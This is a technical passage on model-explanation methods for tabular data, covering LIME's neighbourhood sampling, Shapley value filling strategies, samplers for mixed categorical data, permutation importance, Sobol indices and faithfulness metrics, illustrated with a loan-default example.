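Another problem is that few neighbours share a rare level. If an applicant's level covers 0.1% of the training data, only about five of the 5,000 neighbours will have it, and its coefficient will depend on those five, whose other features also vary. Gruber points out that a very rare level may not be drawn at all, in which case the surrogate contains no information about it.

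### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the default Python version computes when the number of neighbours is large. Let B be the number of bins and f the model's output. Ignoring the ridge penalty, their formula for the coefficient of feature j can be written as

β_j = Bc/(Bc − 1) × (E_π[f | same bin] − E_π[f]), where c = 1/B + (1 − 1/B) exp(−1/(2ν²))

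E_π is the average over neighbours, weighted by closeness, and "same bin" means the neighbour falls in the original's bin on feature j. The factor in front converts a difference from the overall average into a difference from the average of neighbours in other bins. This is the same calculation as for housing above, with bins in place of levels. Garreau and von Luxburg assume all features are continuous, but their algebra also applies to categorical features because the software treats a bin as a category.

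If the model does not use a feature, the surrogate's coefficient for that feature is zero apart from sampling noise. If the model is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, each coefficient depends only on its own feature. If the model is linear, each coefficient is the model's slope for that feature times a constant that depends on the bins.

That constant is the same for everyone in a bin, so attributions can change abruptly at a bin boundary. Suppose that debt in the loan score s has a standard normal distribution. The quartile boundaries are then −0.67, 0 and 0.67, and the coefficient for debt is about −0.35 for anyone between −0.67 and 0 and about +0.35 for anyone between 0 and 0.67. Two applicants with debts of −0.01 and 0.01 therefore get attributions of opposite sign, although their scores differ by only 0.016.

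Trees can produce worse results. The toy tree described earlier gives a default probability of 0.30 for debts up to 0.6 and 0.45 for larger debts. An applicant with a debt of 0.65 therefore gets 0.45, the highest probability the tree can give. But nearly all her neighbours in the bin from 0 to 0.67 have debts below 0.6, so the coefficient for her debt is about −0.04. A reader would take this to mean that her debt lowers her risk. Garreau and von Luxburg warn of such misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into boxes.

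A coefficient can also be zero. This happens when the average value inside the original's bin equals the average over the other bins, as it does for a middle bin in symmetric data. Garreau and von Luxburg show this for a linear model of ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, at a record near the centre. With four bins the coefficients are clearly nonzero, but with five they are all about zero. In the loan example, moving from four bins to five would change the applicant's debt coefficient from 0.35 to 0.54. The coefficient would become zero for anyone whose debt is within a quarter of a standard deviation of the average.

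They regard this as a fault, since changing the bins can erase a meaningful feature. That is too harsh if the reader knows that the coefficient compares a record with the rest of the data, because average debt does contribute nothing relative to the average applicant. But it is a fault if the reader thinks the coefficient measures how much the model uses debt, and a bar chart of LIME coefficients encourages that interpretation.

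The effect of the bandwidth depends on how the software measures distance. Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier, simplified analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), used the actual distance between the neighbour and the record instead of counting mismatched bins. Their test model, 10x₁ − 10x₂, depends equally on both features. The coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a bandwidth of 1, but at 0.53 the second feature disappeared from the explanation. This can't happen for a linear model with the default weights, because the bandwidth cancels, as w did for housing.

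For curved models, the bandwidth still matters under the default weights. On a smooth regression model of wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that a coefficient changed sign as the bandwidth varied. They also state that all coefficients go to zero as the bandwidth does. In practice, this happens because of the ridge penalty. Without the penalty, their formula gives each coefficient a limit that is generally not zero. This limit is the effect of moving the corresponding feature out of its bin while all the others stay in theirs.

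They recommend a large bandwidth and consider the default satisfactory. (They give it as √(0.75d), while the package uses the slightly smaller 0.75√d.) A large bandwidth avoids the unstable range, but it can make all the weights nearly equal. The coefficient then compares the record's bin with the whole training distribution, and the explanation is no longer local in any useful sense.

### Other neighbourhoods

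A simple way to keep neighbours closer to the record is to change only some of its features. Mehdi and Tiwary (2024), in *Thermodynamics-inspired Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, perturb each feature with probability 0.5. They perturb numerical features by adding Gaussian noise scaled by the standard deviation, and categorical features by resampling from the training data. In a table with 32 features, each neighbour keeps about 16 original values. The loan applicant would still own her home in 80% of neighbours, compared with 60% under LIME's rule. Among neighbours who don't own, renters would still outnumber others seven to one, so with debt fixed the coefficient would remain −0.194.

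Mehdi and Tiwary also change the neighbours' weights. They project the neighbours onto the single direction that best separates those the model puts in the class from those it doesn't. They then measure distance along that direction, whereas Euclidean distance also counts irrelevant columns. In their molecular data, adding a column of pure noise noticeably distorted the Euclidean weights but had little effect on the projected ones.

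The default sampler in Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, keeps each feature with probability 0.5 and otherwise sets it to a baseline value, rather than drawing a replacement level. With debt fixed, the applicant's coefficient is −0.171 if the baseline is renting, −0.357 if it is other housing, and 0 if it is all zeros, which again counts as owning. The user also has to supply a mask that groups the one-hot columns, or the software will switch them on and off separately. Captum draws only 50 samples by default, but users can supply their own sampler.

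*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes several variants that keep the surrogate linear but change where the neighbours come from or how far they spread:

| Variant | Source of the neighbours |
|---|---|
| GLIME | a distribution with the closeness weights built in |
| DLIME | real training records, grouped into clusters |
| GMM-LIME | a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training data |
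| sLIME | random perturbations, with a scale chosen for each record |

GLIME addresses the problem of tiny weights, which let the ridge penalty dominate. It draws more neighbours close to the record instead of drawing distant ones and giving them little weight. But if the closeness measure treats all levels other than the record's own alike, building it into the sampler does not change the mix of renters and others.

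DLIME's neighbours are real records, so none of them is impossible, and repeated runs give identical results. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene note in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* that relying on one cluster can reduce local accuracy. A Gaussian mixture or another generative model can supply any number of neighbours while keeping the correlations in the data. But a Gaussian mixture will produce fractions in one-hot columns, so the analyst needs a generator that can handle categories.

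Neighbours with correlated features also remove LIME's guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets a zero coefficient. That guarantee depends on LIME drawing the features independently. Suppose the lender's model used only housing, and people in other housing carried more debt than renters. Among neighbours who don't own, more debt would go with a higher predicted probability, and a surrogate with a single "owns" indicator would give debt a positive coefficient. A separate column for each kind of housing fixes this case. More generally, a realistic neighbourhood makes it harder to distinguish the features the model uses from those that are only correlated with them.

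### Fidelity scores on the sampler's own points

Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene compared five noise distributions (Beta, Gamma, Gaussian, Pareto and Weibull) for explaining classifiers of network traffic. Their data had 25 numeric features and seven binary ones. They trained four classifiers and tried three surrogates: ridge regression, a decision tree and a random forest. For each setting they explained one record from each of three classes, repeating each explanation 30 times with 5,000 neighbours.

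They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The decision-tree surrogate scored about 1.000 under Beta, Gamma and Gaussian noise for all four classifiers. Ridge regression sometimes scored below 0.2, including 0.047 for one boosted-tree classifier under Gaussian noise. They conclude that tree surrogates with well-chosen noise give much more faithful explanations.

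The near-perfect scores are weak evidence for this. By their definition, R² is typically computed on LIME's own neighbours, which are also the points the surrogate was fitted to. A regression tree with no depth limit can reproduce any outputs on distinct points, even random numbers, by giving each point its own leaf. The random forest's slightly lower scores, often above 0.90 but about 0.85 in some Gaussian settings, are consistent with this explanation, because each of its trees normally leaves out about a third of the points. Ridge regression's score of 0.047 is more informative, because a surrogate that can't fit even its own neighbours is certainly a poor description of the model there.

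Testing on fresh neighbours from the same sampler would expose the memorising, but it still couldn't rank the samplers, because each would be tested on different neighbours. The loan example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. The table compares three ways of drawing the applicant's housing, with debt fixed and the "owns" indicator as the surrogate's only input. The third sampler never changes the applicant's housing.

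| Sampler used for fitting | Coefficient | R² on its own neighbours | R² on levels drawn by share | R² on equally likely levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training shares | −0.194 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Uniform | −0.264 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Own and rent only | −0.171 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

The third sampler scores perfectly on its own neighbours because it leaves out the housing level where the model's prediction is highest, and an indicator with two values can always fit the other two levels exactly. It does worse on either common test than the sampler that matches that test.

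A fair comparison therefore needs to test all the samplers on the same points, drawn separately from the points used for fitting. The choice of test points still determines which sampler scores best, so it should match the question. Levels should be drawn in proportion to their frequency in the data if the question is about typical applicants, and with equal probability if it is about each alternative level.

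The study's stability results have a similar limitation. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene compared the ten top-ranked features across runs by their Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The decision-tree surrogate scored 0.71 for a decision-tree classifier under Gaussian noise, or about eight shared features out of ten, and 0.99 for a nearest-neighbour classifier under Pareto noise. These scores show how much the random draws matter, but a sampler can produce the same wrong explanation every time, and 30 runs on each of three records provide little evidence about other records.

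### Three checks

The first check is to repeat the explanation with different random seeds. Gruber did this 100 times for a random forest trained on Boston house prices and found wider intervals for an extreme record than for an average one. More neighbours made the coefficients much more stable. The R package's default bins were less stable than its other two options at almost every sample size, which is a good reason to switch them off.

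Repeated runs with one sampler can show whether there are enough neighbours, but not whether the sampler draws suitable ones. With 5,000 neighbours and debt fixed, the loan applicant's coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.0014 between runs. Switching from drawing by share to drawing uniformly changes the coefficient by 0.070, fifty times that standard deviation.

The analyst should run a second sampler, keeping the weights and the surrogate the same. Burger designed a comparison of six samplers this way. One draws a second neighbourhood from the same pool of records, which measures ordinary sampling variation, and another shuffles the categorical columns independently. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) similarly compares the effect of binning census data with the variation between seeds. For categorical features, the easiest second sampler to run draws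 the levels uniformly. If changing the sampler moves the coefficient much more than changing the seed does, the analyst should report each alternative level separately.

The last check is the share of implausible neighbours. It matters because anyone who controls the model can manipulate explanations that depend on off-distribution neighbours. Written rules can catch impossible records, such as a Sunday marked as a working day, and a detector trained on separate real records can flag unusual ones. The analyst should weight each neighbour by its closeness when counting, since neighbours with little weight have little effect on the explanation, and should compare the result with the rate for real records, as Burger did.

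A high share doesn't prove the explanation is wrong. Gruber encountered no distortion from unrealistic neighbours, and attributes this to the models being well regularised where data were sparse. The analyst can test for distortion by removing the flagged neighbours, refitting the surrogate and seeing whether the coefficients change.

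## Filling in removed features for Shapley values and global importance

Shapley values divide the difference between a record's prediction and the average prediction among the features, and the shares add up exactly to that difference. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to add up this way. Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in cooperative game theory to share a payout among players. In a model explanation, the features are the players and the prediction is the payout.

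The calculation needs a value function v(S), the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature j is the amount by which learning j changes this expectation, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known:

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. With two features, φ_j is the average of the change when j comes first and the change when it comes second.

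A model needs a value for every feature, so to estimate v(S), software keeps the features in S, repeatedly fills in the others with random draws, and averages the outputs. The perturbation model is the distribution of those draws, and changing it can change every v(S) except the one where S contains every feature.

If debt is normally distributed and independent of housing, the loan applicant's expected default probability is 0.358 when neither feature is known, 0.432 when only her debt is known, 0.293 when only her housing is known, and 0.354 when both are known. Debt therefore adds 0.074 if it comes first and 0.061 if it comes second, which gives it a Shapley value of 0.067. The value for housing is −0.071. The two nearly cancel, so her risk is close to average. If the software fills in housing with equally likely levels instead of using their overall shares, the value for housing becomes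 −0.164, more than twice the original magnitude.

The number of sets doubles with each added feature. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) puts the practical limit for an exact calculation at about ten features. Beyond that, the common method Kernel SHAP samples the sets and fits the Shapley values by weighted least squares.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

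When features are correlated, the analyst has to decide whether the known features should influence the draws for the missing ones. Take two binary features, A and B. Each is 1 half the time, they agree in 90% of records, and the model outputs A and ignores B. For a record with A = B = 1, the value function is:

| Known features | v(S), marginal sampling | v(S), conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
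| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Marginal and conditional sampling differ only in the row for B. Marginal sampling draws A without regard to B, so A = 1 half the time. Conditional sampling draws A given B = 1, which makes A = 1 likely. Under marginal sampling, the Shapley values are 0.5 for A and 0 for B. Under conditional sampling, they are ½(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3 for A and ½(0.4 + 0) = 0.2 for B, even though the model doesn't use B.

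Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of this example in which A and B always agree, and conclude that conditional sampling is a mistake. They distinguish a person's real features from the values that someone enters into the program. In the world, A and B may be linked in any number of ways. Inside the program, the inputs cause the output, and setting one input leaves the others as they were. The effect of setting an input is therefore an average over the ordinary distribution of the other inputs, which is marginal sampling. (Only the link between the known and the missing features is broken. The missing features still come as a block from the same joint distribution, whereas LIME draws each one separately.)

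Aas and colleagues instead want v(S) to be the best guess of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. Under squared error, that guess is the conditional expectation. On this view, marginal sampling is a crude approximation that fails when features are dependent. Janzing and colleagues agree on the formula and the numbers it gives, but they consider those numbers correct even when features are dependent.

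Critics of marginal sampling mainly object that it relies on records that hardly exist. In the example, when only B = 1 is given, half of the draws have A = 0, although only 5% of real records combine these values. If the model is changed to output 1 instead of 0 for those records alone, B's marginal attribution jumps from 0 to 0.225, while its conditional attribution moves only from 0.2 to 0.225. Defenders of marginal sampling can answer that B now affects the model's output, and that a person with that combination would get a different result. This is a good answer if such people apply, but not if the combination is impossible.

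A drawback of conditional sampling is that attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference for 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index, but when they added it to the list of features to explain, it received credit under conditional sampling and the other features lost some. Similarly, A's value falls from 0.5 when it is the only feature listed to 0.3 when B is added. If A and B always agreed, conditional sampling would give each of them 0.25 whether the model used A, B or both.

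Chen and colleagues see a use for crediting an excluded feature, because the credit can reveal that the model depends on the feature through proxies. They add that a plain correlation analysis can find proxies too. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) also objects that explanations that are "true to the model" leave out the setting in which people use the model, and so are little help in judging its effect on real populations. If B marks membership of a social group and the model approves everyone with A = 1, the marginal attribution of B is zero even though 90% of the group and 10% of everyone else get approved. This is a fair reason not to rely on the marginal attribution alone, but the two approval rates show the disparity more plainly than a conditional attribution of 0.2 does.

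Researchers with scientific questions about the data can also keep marginal sampling and change the model. In Chen and colleagues' gene experiment, conditional sampling had found more of the relevant genes than marginal sampling for a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. When they switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over such a group, marginal attributions also spread credit across the group.

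A third option uses causal knowledge. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines attributions by the total effect of a feature, including its effect through other features. If B causes A, setting B to 1 makes A = 1 in 90% of cases, and the values are again 0.3 and 0.2. If A causes B, or if something else causes both, setting B does not change A, and the values are 0.5 and 0. The analyst has to know the causal order, which can rarely be determined from the data alone.

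Marginal sampling is the better default for the loan applicant who asks what drove this lender's decision, provided that the filled-in records are possible. Conditional sampling suits questions about what can be inferred from a feature's value, and it needs a good sampler.

### Conditional samplers for mixed data

Conditional sampling is harder because it requires a model of how the missing features depend on the known ones for every set S. Aas and colleagues proposed several methods for numeric features. One fits a multivariate normal distribution. With two standardised features whose correlation is r, it draws the missing one with mean r times the known value and variance 1 − r². Another, the Gaussian copula, uses ranks to convert each column to normal scores, samples in the same way and converts back, so it can handle skewed columns. The third weights real training records by how close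 they are on the known features. In a simulation with three normal features and a linear model, all three methods came closer than marginal sampling to the true conditional Shapley values once the correlation passed 0.05.

None of these methods handles categories directly. If an analyst passes them one-hot columns, the normal distribution fills in fractions of a level. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) used integer codes instead when they compared the Gaussian sampler in *xplainfi*, their R package for measuring feature importance, with the one in another package, fippy. On a bicycle-rental data set with its categories coded this way, the two packages gave different conditional importance to the year and to whether the day was a working day, though they agreed almost everywhere else. Burk and colleagues suspect that the disagreement came from small differences between the samplers, combined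 with applying them to categorical data, for which neither was suited.

*Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas, 2020) fits a conditional inference tree for each set S, with the known features as inputs and all the missing features together as the response. At each node, the algorithm tests whether any known feature is related to the response, and splits on the most strongly related one if the test is significant. To fill in a record, the method finds its leaf and copies the missing features from a random training record in that leaf. The copied values are always valid levels, and they fit each other because they come from the same record. They may still clash with the known features if the leaf is broad.

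How broad each leaf is depends on the significance threshold for splitting. Redelmeier and colleagues split whenever the p-value is below 0.5. The tree sampler in xplainfi, which Burk's manual *Feature Importance Methods for Global Explanations* marks as experimental, uses a default threshold of 0.05. It will therefore split less often and, where dependence is weak, draw values closer to marginal ones.

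One test used ten categorical features with four levels each, built from normal variables with a correlation of 0.5. The mean absolute error of the Shapley values was 0.061 with trees and 0.218 with marginal sampling. Redelmeier and colleagues write that their trees always beat the methods that need one-hot columns, but their figures contain a few exceptions at correlations of 0.1 and 0.3. With two numeric and two categorical features, the Gaussian method on one-hot columns did best at correlations from 0.1 to 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, its error was 0.242, compared with 0.092 for the trees.

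The Gaussian method's good results may not carry over to nonlinear models. The model in these tests was linear, so v(S) depended only on the average of the filled-in columns, and that average can be right even when the individual values are impossible fractions. The output of a tree model or a neural network would depend on the individual fractions.

**Variational autoencoders.** Fitting a tree for each set becomes slow, since M features give 2^M sets. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, train one neural network for all of them. During training they hide a random selection of features in each record, and the network learns to fill them in. Its encoder turns the known features into a distribution over a few latent variables. The decoder takes a draw from this distribution and returns a mean and variance for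 each missing numeric feature and a probability for each level of each missing categorical feature. The software then draws a level from those probabilities, so each filled-in category is always a valid level.

They compared their method with trees and marginal sampling on two numeric features and two categories with four levels each, using 1,000 training records. The figures are mean absolute errors relative to the true conditional Shapley values:

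| Correlation | Marginal sampling | Inference trees | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| 0.3 | 0.220 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.115 | 0.079 |
| 0.8 | 0.562 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.095 | 0.063 |

When the features are independent, the autoencoder's error is more than twice that of the other two methods. With 100 training records, the trees had a lower error than the autoencoder up to a correlation of 0.3. With 5,000 records, the autoencoder had the lowest error of the three at correlations of 0.1 and above.

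In larger tables, the methods differ more in running time than in error. With 50 numeric features and 50 two-level categorical features, explaining 500 records took about 40 hours of processor time with trees, under five hours with the autoencoder and under two with marginal sampling. All three used a sample of 1,000 sets. Olsen and colleagues also found that it helped to train the autoencoder only on the sets that the Shapley calculation would use.

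Both teams made their categories by cutting a normal variable into intervals, and both explained linear models, because the true Shapley values would otherwise have taken too long to compute. Even so, computing them took Olsen and colleagues 244 processor days. Categories made this way have a hidden order, unlike housing status, whose links to other features may also be less regular. The size of these errors is therefore a weak guide to what a lender would see. The finding that marginal sampling moves further from the conditional values as dependence grows is much more reliable, since it follows from the definitions.

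**Adversarial random forests** are the most recent of these samplers and the default in xplainfi. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the sampler is trained. The software shuffles every column separately to make fake records, then trains a random forest to tell real records from fake ones. To tell them apart, the forest has to split where the features depend on each other. The software then makes better fakes by sampling within the forest's leaves, trains a new forest against those, and stops when the forest does no better than guessing. At that point the features should be independent inside each leaf, so the software can model each one there with a simple distribution, using a table of shares for a categorical feature and a density for a numeric one.

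To fill in a missing feature, the software gives each leaf a weight proportional to its share of the data times the probability of the known values in that leaf. It then samples a leaf according to these weights and draws the missing value from that leaf. The same forest works for every set S without refitting.

Smaller leaves make the draws depend more on the known features. For A and B, a split on B gives one leaf where A = 1 in 90% of records and another where A = 1 in 10%. Knowing B = 1 rules out the second leaf, so the software draws A correctly. If the minimum leaf size prevents that split, the software draws A from the whole data set, v for B falls back to 0.5, and B's Shapley value drops from 0.2 to 0. Blesch and colleagues explain that when leaves are very small, the replacement hardly differs from the original, so an important feature can look unimportant. In the package, Burk sets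 the minimum to 20 records and the number of trees to 10. The manual also describes a simpler sampler that copies the missing values from one of the five nearest records by Gower distance. It handles categories, but Gower distance treats all different levels as equally far apart.

Burk and colleagues' 2026 benchmark doesn't show which of these is most accurate on mixed data. It compares software packages, and for the conditional methods it uses only the Gaussian sampler, the one sampler both packages had.

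An analyst can rank the samplers on real data with a criterion that Olsen and colleagues use. It is the squared difference between the model's output and the estimate of v(S), averaged over records and sets S. The true conditional expectation has the lowest possible average, so a lower score indicates a better conditional sampler. In the two-feature case, the score for the set containing only B is 0.09 with the right conditional distribution and 0.25 with marginal sampling. The criterion favours conditional sampling whenever features are dependent, so it can't show whether conditional sampling was the right choice. It can also misrank samplers with similar scores, because errors in v(S) may cancel in the Shapley formula. In one of Olsen and colleagues' tests with ten numeric features, the Gaussian method scored slightly better than the autoencoder, but its Shapley values were 33% less accurate.

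Any sampler the analyst chooses should include the categorical features. Olsen and colleagues explained a model that predicts the age of abalones, a kind of sea snail, from seven measurements and the animal's sex. An earlier study of the same data had dropped sex because its sampler couldn't handle categorical features. For one of the three animals that Olsen and colleagues show in detail, sex was the most important feature.

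### One-hot columns as separate players

If a model takes one-hot columns, explanation software may treat each column as a player and leave the analyst to add up the columns' Shapley values. The sum generally differs from the Shapley value of the categorical feature treated as a single player.

Consider a lender who approves only people who own a home and have low debt. Half of all applicants have low debt, the three kinds of housing are equally common, and the two features are independent. The output is 1 for an approved applicant and 1/6 on average, so the Shapley values of an approved applicant add up to 5/6. How they divide depends on the encoding, even if the software only ever fills in valid kinds of housing:

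| How housing enters | Housing, total | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Three columns | 0.458 | 0.375 |
| Two columns, "other" dropped | 0.486 | 0.347 |
| Two columns, "own" dropped | 0.528 | 0.306 |

The extra players create sets in which housing is only partly known. If "rent" is the only housing column in the set and its value is 0, the applicant either owns or has other housing, and adding her debt contributes an amount between what it would contribute with housing unknown and with housing known. The Shapley formula also averages over these intermediate cases. Their number and weight depend on the number of columns and which level the encoding drops, and neither is related to the lender's decision.

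The sum is correct when housing doesn't interact with the other features in the model and is independent of them in the data, because debt then contributes the same amount however much is known about housing. The sum is correct for the loan score s, where the columns for "rent" and "other" get −0.245 and −0.075, which add up to the −0.32 that owning gets when housing is treated as one player. For the probability p, the sum is slightly off.

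Marginal sampling also produces invalid housing values again if the housing columns are treated separately. If the software keeps an applicant's "own" column at 1 and takes the other two columns from a random applicant, 40% of the copies have two kinds of housing.

Splitting the category into one-hot columns also makes the computation take longer. Replacing one feature with ten columns multiplies the number of sets by 512. Redelmeier and colleagues ran their tree sampler on three features with four levels each, first as whole features and then as one-hot columns. The one-hot version took almost 80 times as long, and at a correlation of 0.9 its error was 0.068, compared with 0.029 for whole features. The software should therefore keep or replace all the columns of a category together and report one value for it.

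### Permutation importance and knockoffs

Global importance measures describe a model's behaviour over a whole data set. Permutation importance is the simplest. The analyst shuffles one column of the test data, runs the model again and records how much the average loss rises:

PFI_j = E[L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

L is the loss, Y the true outcome, X̃_j the shuffled feature and X_−j the other features. Shuffling a single feature is marginal sampling, which for a categorical feature means redrawing the category in every record from the overall category shares. It works for both numeric and categorical features, as long as the analyst shuffles a categorical feature's one-hot columns together. In xplainfi, the user can specify which columns to group.

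Conditional permutation importance draws X̃_j from its distribution given the other features, with any of the samplers above. An intermediate version, relative feature importance, conditions on a chosen subset. SAGE, a global form of Shapley value, divides the total reduction in loss among the features, and it too has a marginal and a conditional version. For A and B, if the outcome equals A and the loss is squared error, the measures are:

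| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.18 | 0 |
| SAGE, marginal | 0.25 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Conditioning has different effects in the second and fourth rows. Conditional permutation importance reduces the credit for A because B reveals most of it, and gives B no credit because A is always present when the software replaces B. Conditional SAGE gives B credit because it also includes the case where A is missing, in which B is useful. An analyst who wants to avoid crediting unused features can therefore use conditional permutation importance, although two near-copies of an important feature will then both look unimportant.

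Burk and colleagues give an example with four normally distributed features. The outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but no effect of its own. With a random forest, permutation importance was 6.67 for x₁, 0.15 for x₂ and 1.82 for x₃. The score for x₂ correctly reflects that this forest used x₂ in some splits as a stand-in for x₁, but it would be misleading as a measure of how the outcome depends on x₂. When they replaced features with knockoffs, another random forest gave scores of 3.06, 0.004 and 1.87, and the score for x₂ was no longer statistically significant.

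A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, made without looking at the outcome. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. The copy therefore relates to the other features as the original does, but has no information about the outcome beyond what they provide. Conditional predictive impact replaces a feature with its knockoff and tests whether the loss rises across the test records, which gives a p-value for each feature.

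Burk and colleagues note that few implementations can produce knockoffs for mixed data, and that Gaussian knockoffs are for numeric features. Blesch and colleagues add that the swapping condition is stricter than measuring importance requires, that results from a single set of knockoffs can be unstable, and that conditioning on a different group of features means building new knockoffs. They replace the knockoffs with repeated draws from an adversarial random forest and keep the same test. The test's validity then depends on the sampler. If the forest's leaves are too large, the draws ignore some of the dependence between features, and features that add nothing will come out as significant too often.

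### Sobol indices and the size of the output change

Permutation importance needs the true outcomes. Sobol indices need only the model, because they divide the variance of its output. The total-effect variance of feature j is the variance that remains, on average, when all the other features are known:

T_j = E[Var(f(X) | X_−j)]

Dividing T_j by the variance of f gives the total-effect index. It covers the feature's own effect and all its interactions.

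There is a simple link between T_j and a perturbation test. Let the features be independent, and redraw feature j from its overall distribution to get X̃. For fixed values of the other features, f(X) and f(X̃) are two independent draws from the same distribution. The expected squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, so

E[(f(X̃) − f(X))² | X_−j] = 2 Var(f(X) | X_−j)

and averaging over the other features gives

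E[(f(X̃) − f(X))²] = 2T_j

The earlier noise-stability formula gives the same result if the analyst redraws only one feature. When features are dependent, the derivation still holds for conditional draws but not for marginal ones. Redrawing A given B changes the output with probability 0.18, twice the conditional variance of 0.09, whereas shuffling A changes it with probability 0.5.

For the loan score, the variance of h is 0.182, so redrawing housing should give a mean squared change of 0.363. Adding up the possible changes confirms this:

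2 × (0.6 × 0.35 × 0.7² + 0.6 × 0.05 × 1.5² + 0.35 × 0.05 × 0.8²) = 0.363

Switches between owning and renting account for 57% of the total. The remaining 43% involve the "other" housing level, although only 5% of applicants have it. This breakdown is worth reporting for any categorical feature with a rare level, because the total may depend on predictions that the model learned from few examples.

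The same result explains the size of permutation importance. If the loss is squared error and the model's only errors come from unpredictable noise, shuffling feature j raises the loss by exactly the mean squared change in the output. In Burk and colleagues' example, the importance under such a model would be 2 × 2² = 8 for x₁ and 2 × 1² = 2 for x₃. The forest's values, 6.67 and 1.82, are a little lower because it smooths the relationship.

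This calculation doesn't need a distance between renting and owning, because the software only redraws the level and compares two numerical outputs. Derivative-based sensitivity measures, which average the squared slope of the output with respect to each feature, do need one. The output has no slope with respect to a categorical feature until someone assigns numbers to the levels, and the slope then depends on those numbers. If "own" is coded as 0 and "rent" as 1, the score rises by 0.7 per unit. If "rent" is coded as 10 instead, the score rises by 0.07 per unit, and the squared slope is a hundred times smaller.

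Derivative-based measures also fail for numeric features when the model has jumps. They would give debt no importance in the toy tree from earlier, although debt is the tree's only input and its total-effect variance, 0.0045, equals the total variance of the output.

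## Testing whether an attribution is faithful and stable

An attribution is faithful if changing the features it ranks highest affects the model's output more than changing the others does. It is stable if similar inputs get similar attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues list these as separate qualities, fidelity and continuity, and an explanation can have one without the other. For example, a method that gave every loan applicant the same attribution scores would be perfectly stable, but its scores would contain no information about any individual application.

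Each test needs its own perturbation model, because a test that reuses the explainer's can miss the same errors. Suppose software explains the loan decision by comparing each applicant with someone who has average debt and owns a home, the most common type of housing. The applicant also owns her home, so housing gets a score of 0. A faithfulness test that replaces housing with the most common type leaves her record unchanged, so the score of 0 appears exactly right, even though changing her housing to any other type would reverse the decision.

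### Prediction gaps

OpenXAI, the benchmarking library from Agarwal and colleagues, measures faithfulness with two prediction gaps. The gap on important features (PGI) is the average absolute change in the predicted probability when the software perturbs the k features with the largest attributions and holds the rest fixed. The gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same average when it perturbs only the rest:

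PGI = E|f(x) − f(x̃)|, where x̃ differs from x only in the top k features

PGU = E|f(x) − f(x̃)|, where x̃ differs from x only in the other features

A faithful attribution should have a large PGI and a small PGU. Agarwal and colleagues avoid choosing k by computing both gaps for every k and taking the area under each curve. These measures depend only on how the attribution ranks the features, so an attribution can get the best possible result even if its scores are far too large or too small.

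On mixed data, the relative noise levels of the numeric and categorical features can determine which feature ranking scores higher. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the loan applicant's debt moves her probability of default by 0.0146 on average. Changing her housing in 8% of copies, the rate that OpenXAI's matching rule gives for this noise, moves it by 0.0155 on average, and an explanation that ranks housing first scores slightly higher. At the library's default flip rate of 3%, changes in housing move it by only 0.0058 on average, and an explanation that ranks debt first scores clearly higher.

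Small noise also favours explanations based on slopes. For a logistic regression on census income data, Agarwal and colleagues report a PGI of 0.124 for Vanilla Gradients, 0.126 for LIME, 0.062 for Kernel SHAP and 0.043 for random scores. SHAP scores little better than random, but it attributes the prediction to how an applicant differs from others. An applicant with average debt therefore gets a Shapley value near zero for debt, even though noise in her debt still moves the prediction. The low PGI shows that SHAP is a poor guide to the effect of small changes, but it doesn't show that SHAP divided the prediction wrongly.

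### Ablation studies

An ablation study replaces features one after another, in order of importance, and records how the model's performance falls. An online catalogue of explanation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes two orders. Replacing the most important features first tests whether the model needs them, while starting with the least important tests whether the remaining features are enough.

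*BASED-XAI* examined how the choice of replacement affects the first kind of study. It covered five data sets: a synthetic one, census income, German credit, smartphone activity recognition and spam detection. The first three have both numeric and categorical features. The models were small neural networks, and the explanations came from Deep SHAP, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Each method compares a record with reference data, which the study varied separately from the replacements used in the test. An earlier study had used only one kind of replacement, so its readers couldn't tell whether a reference was good or merely resembled the replacements in the test.

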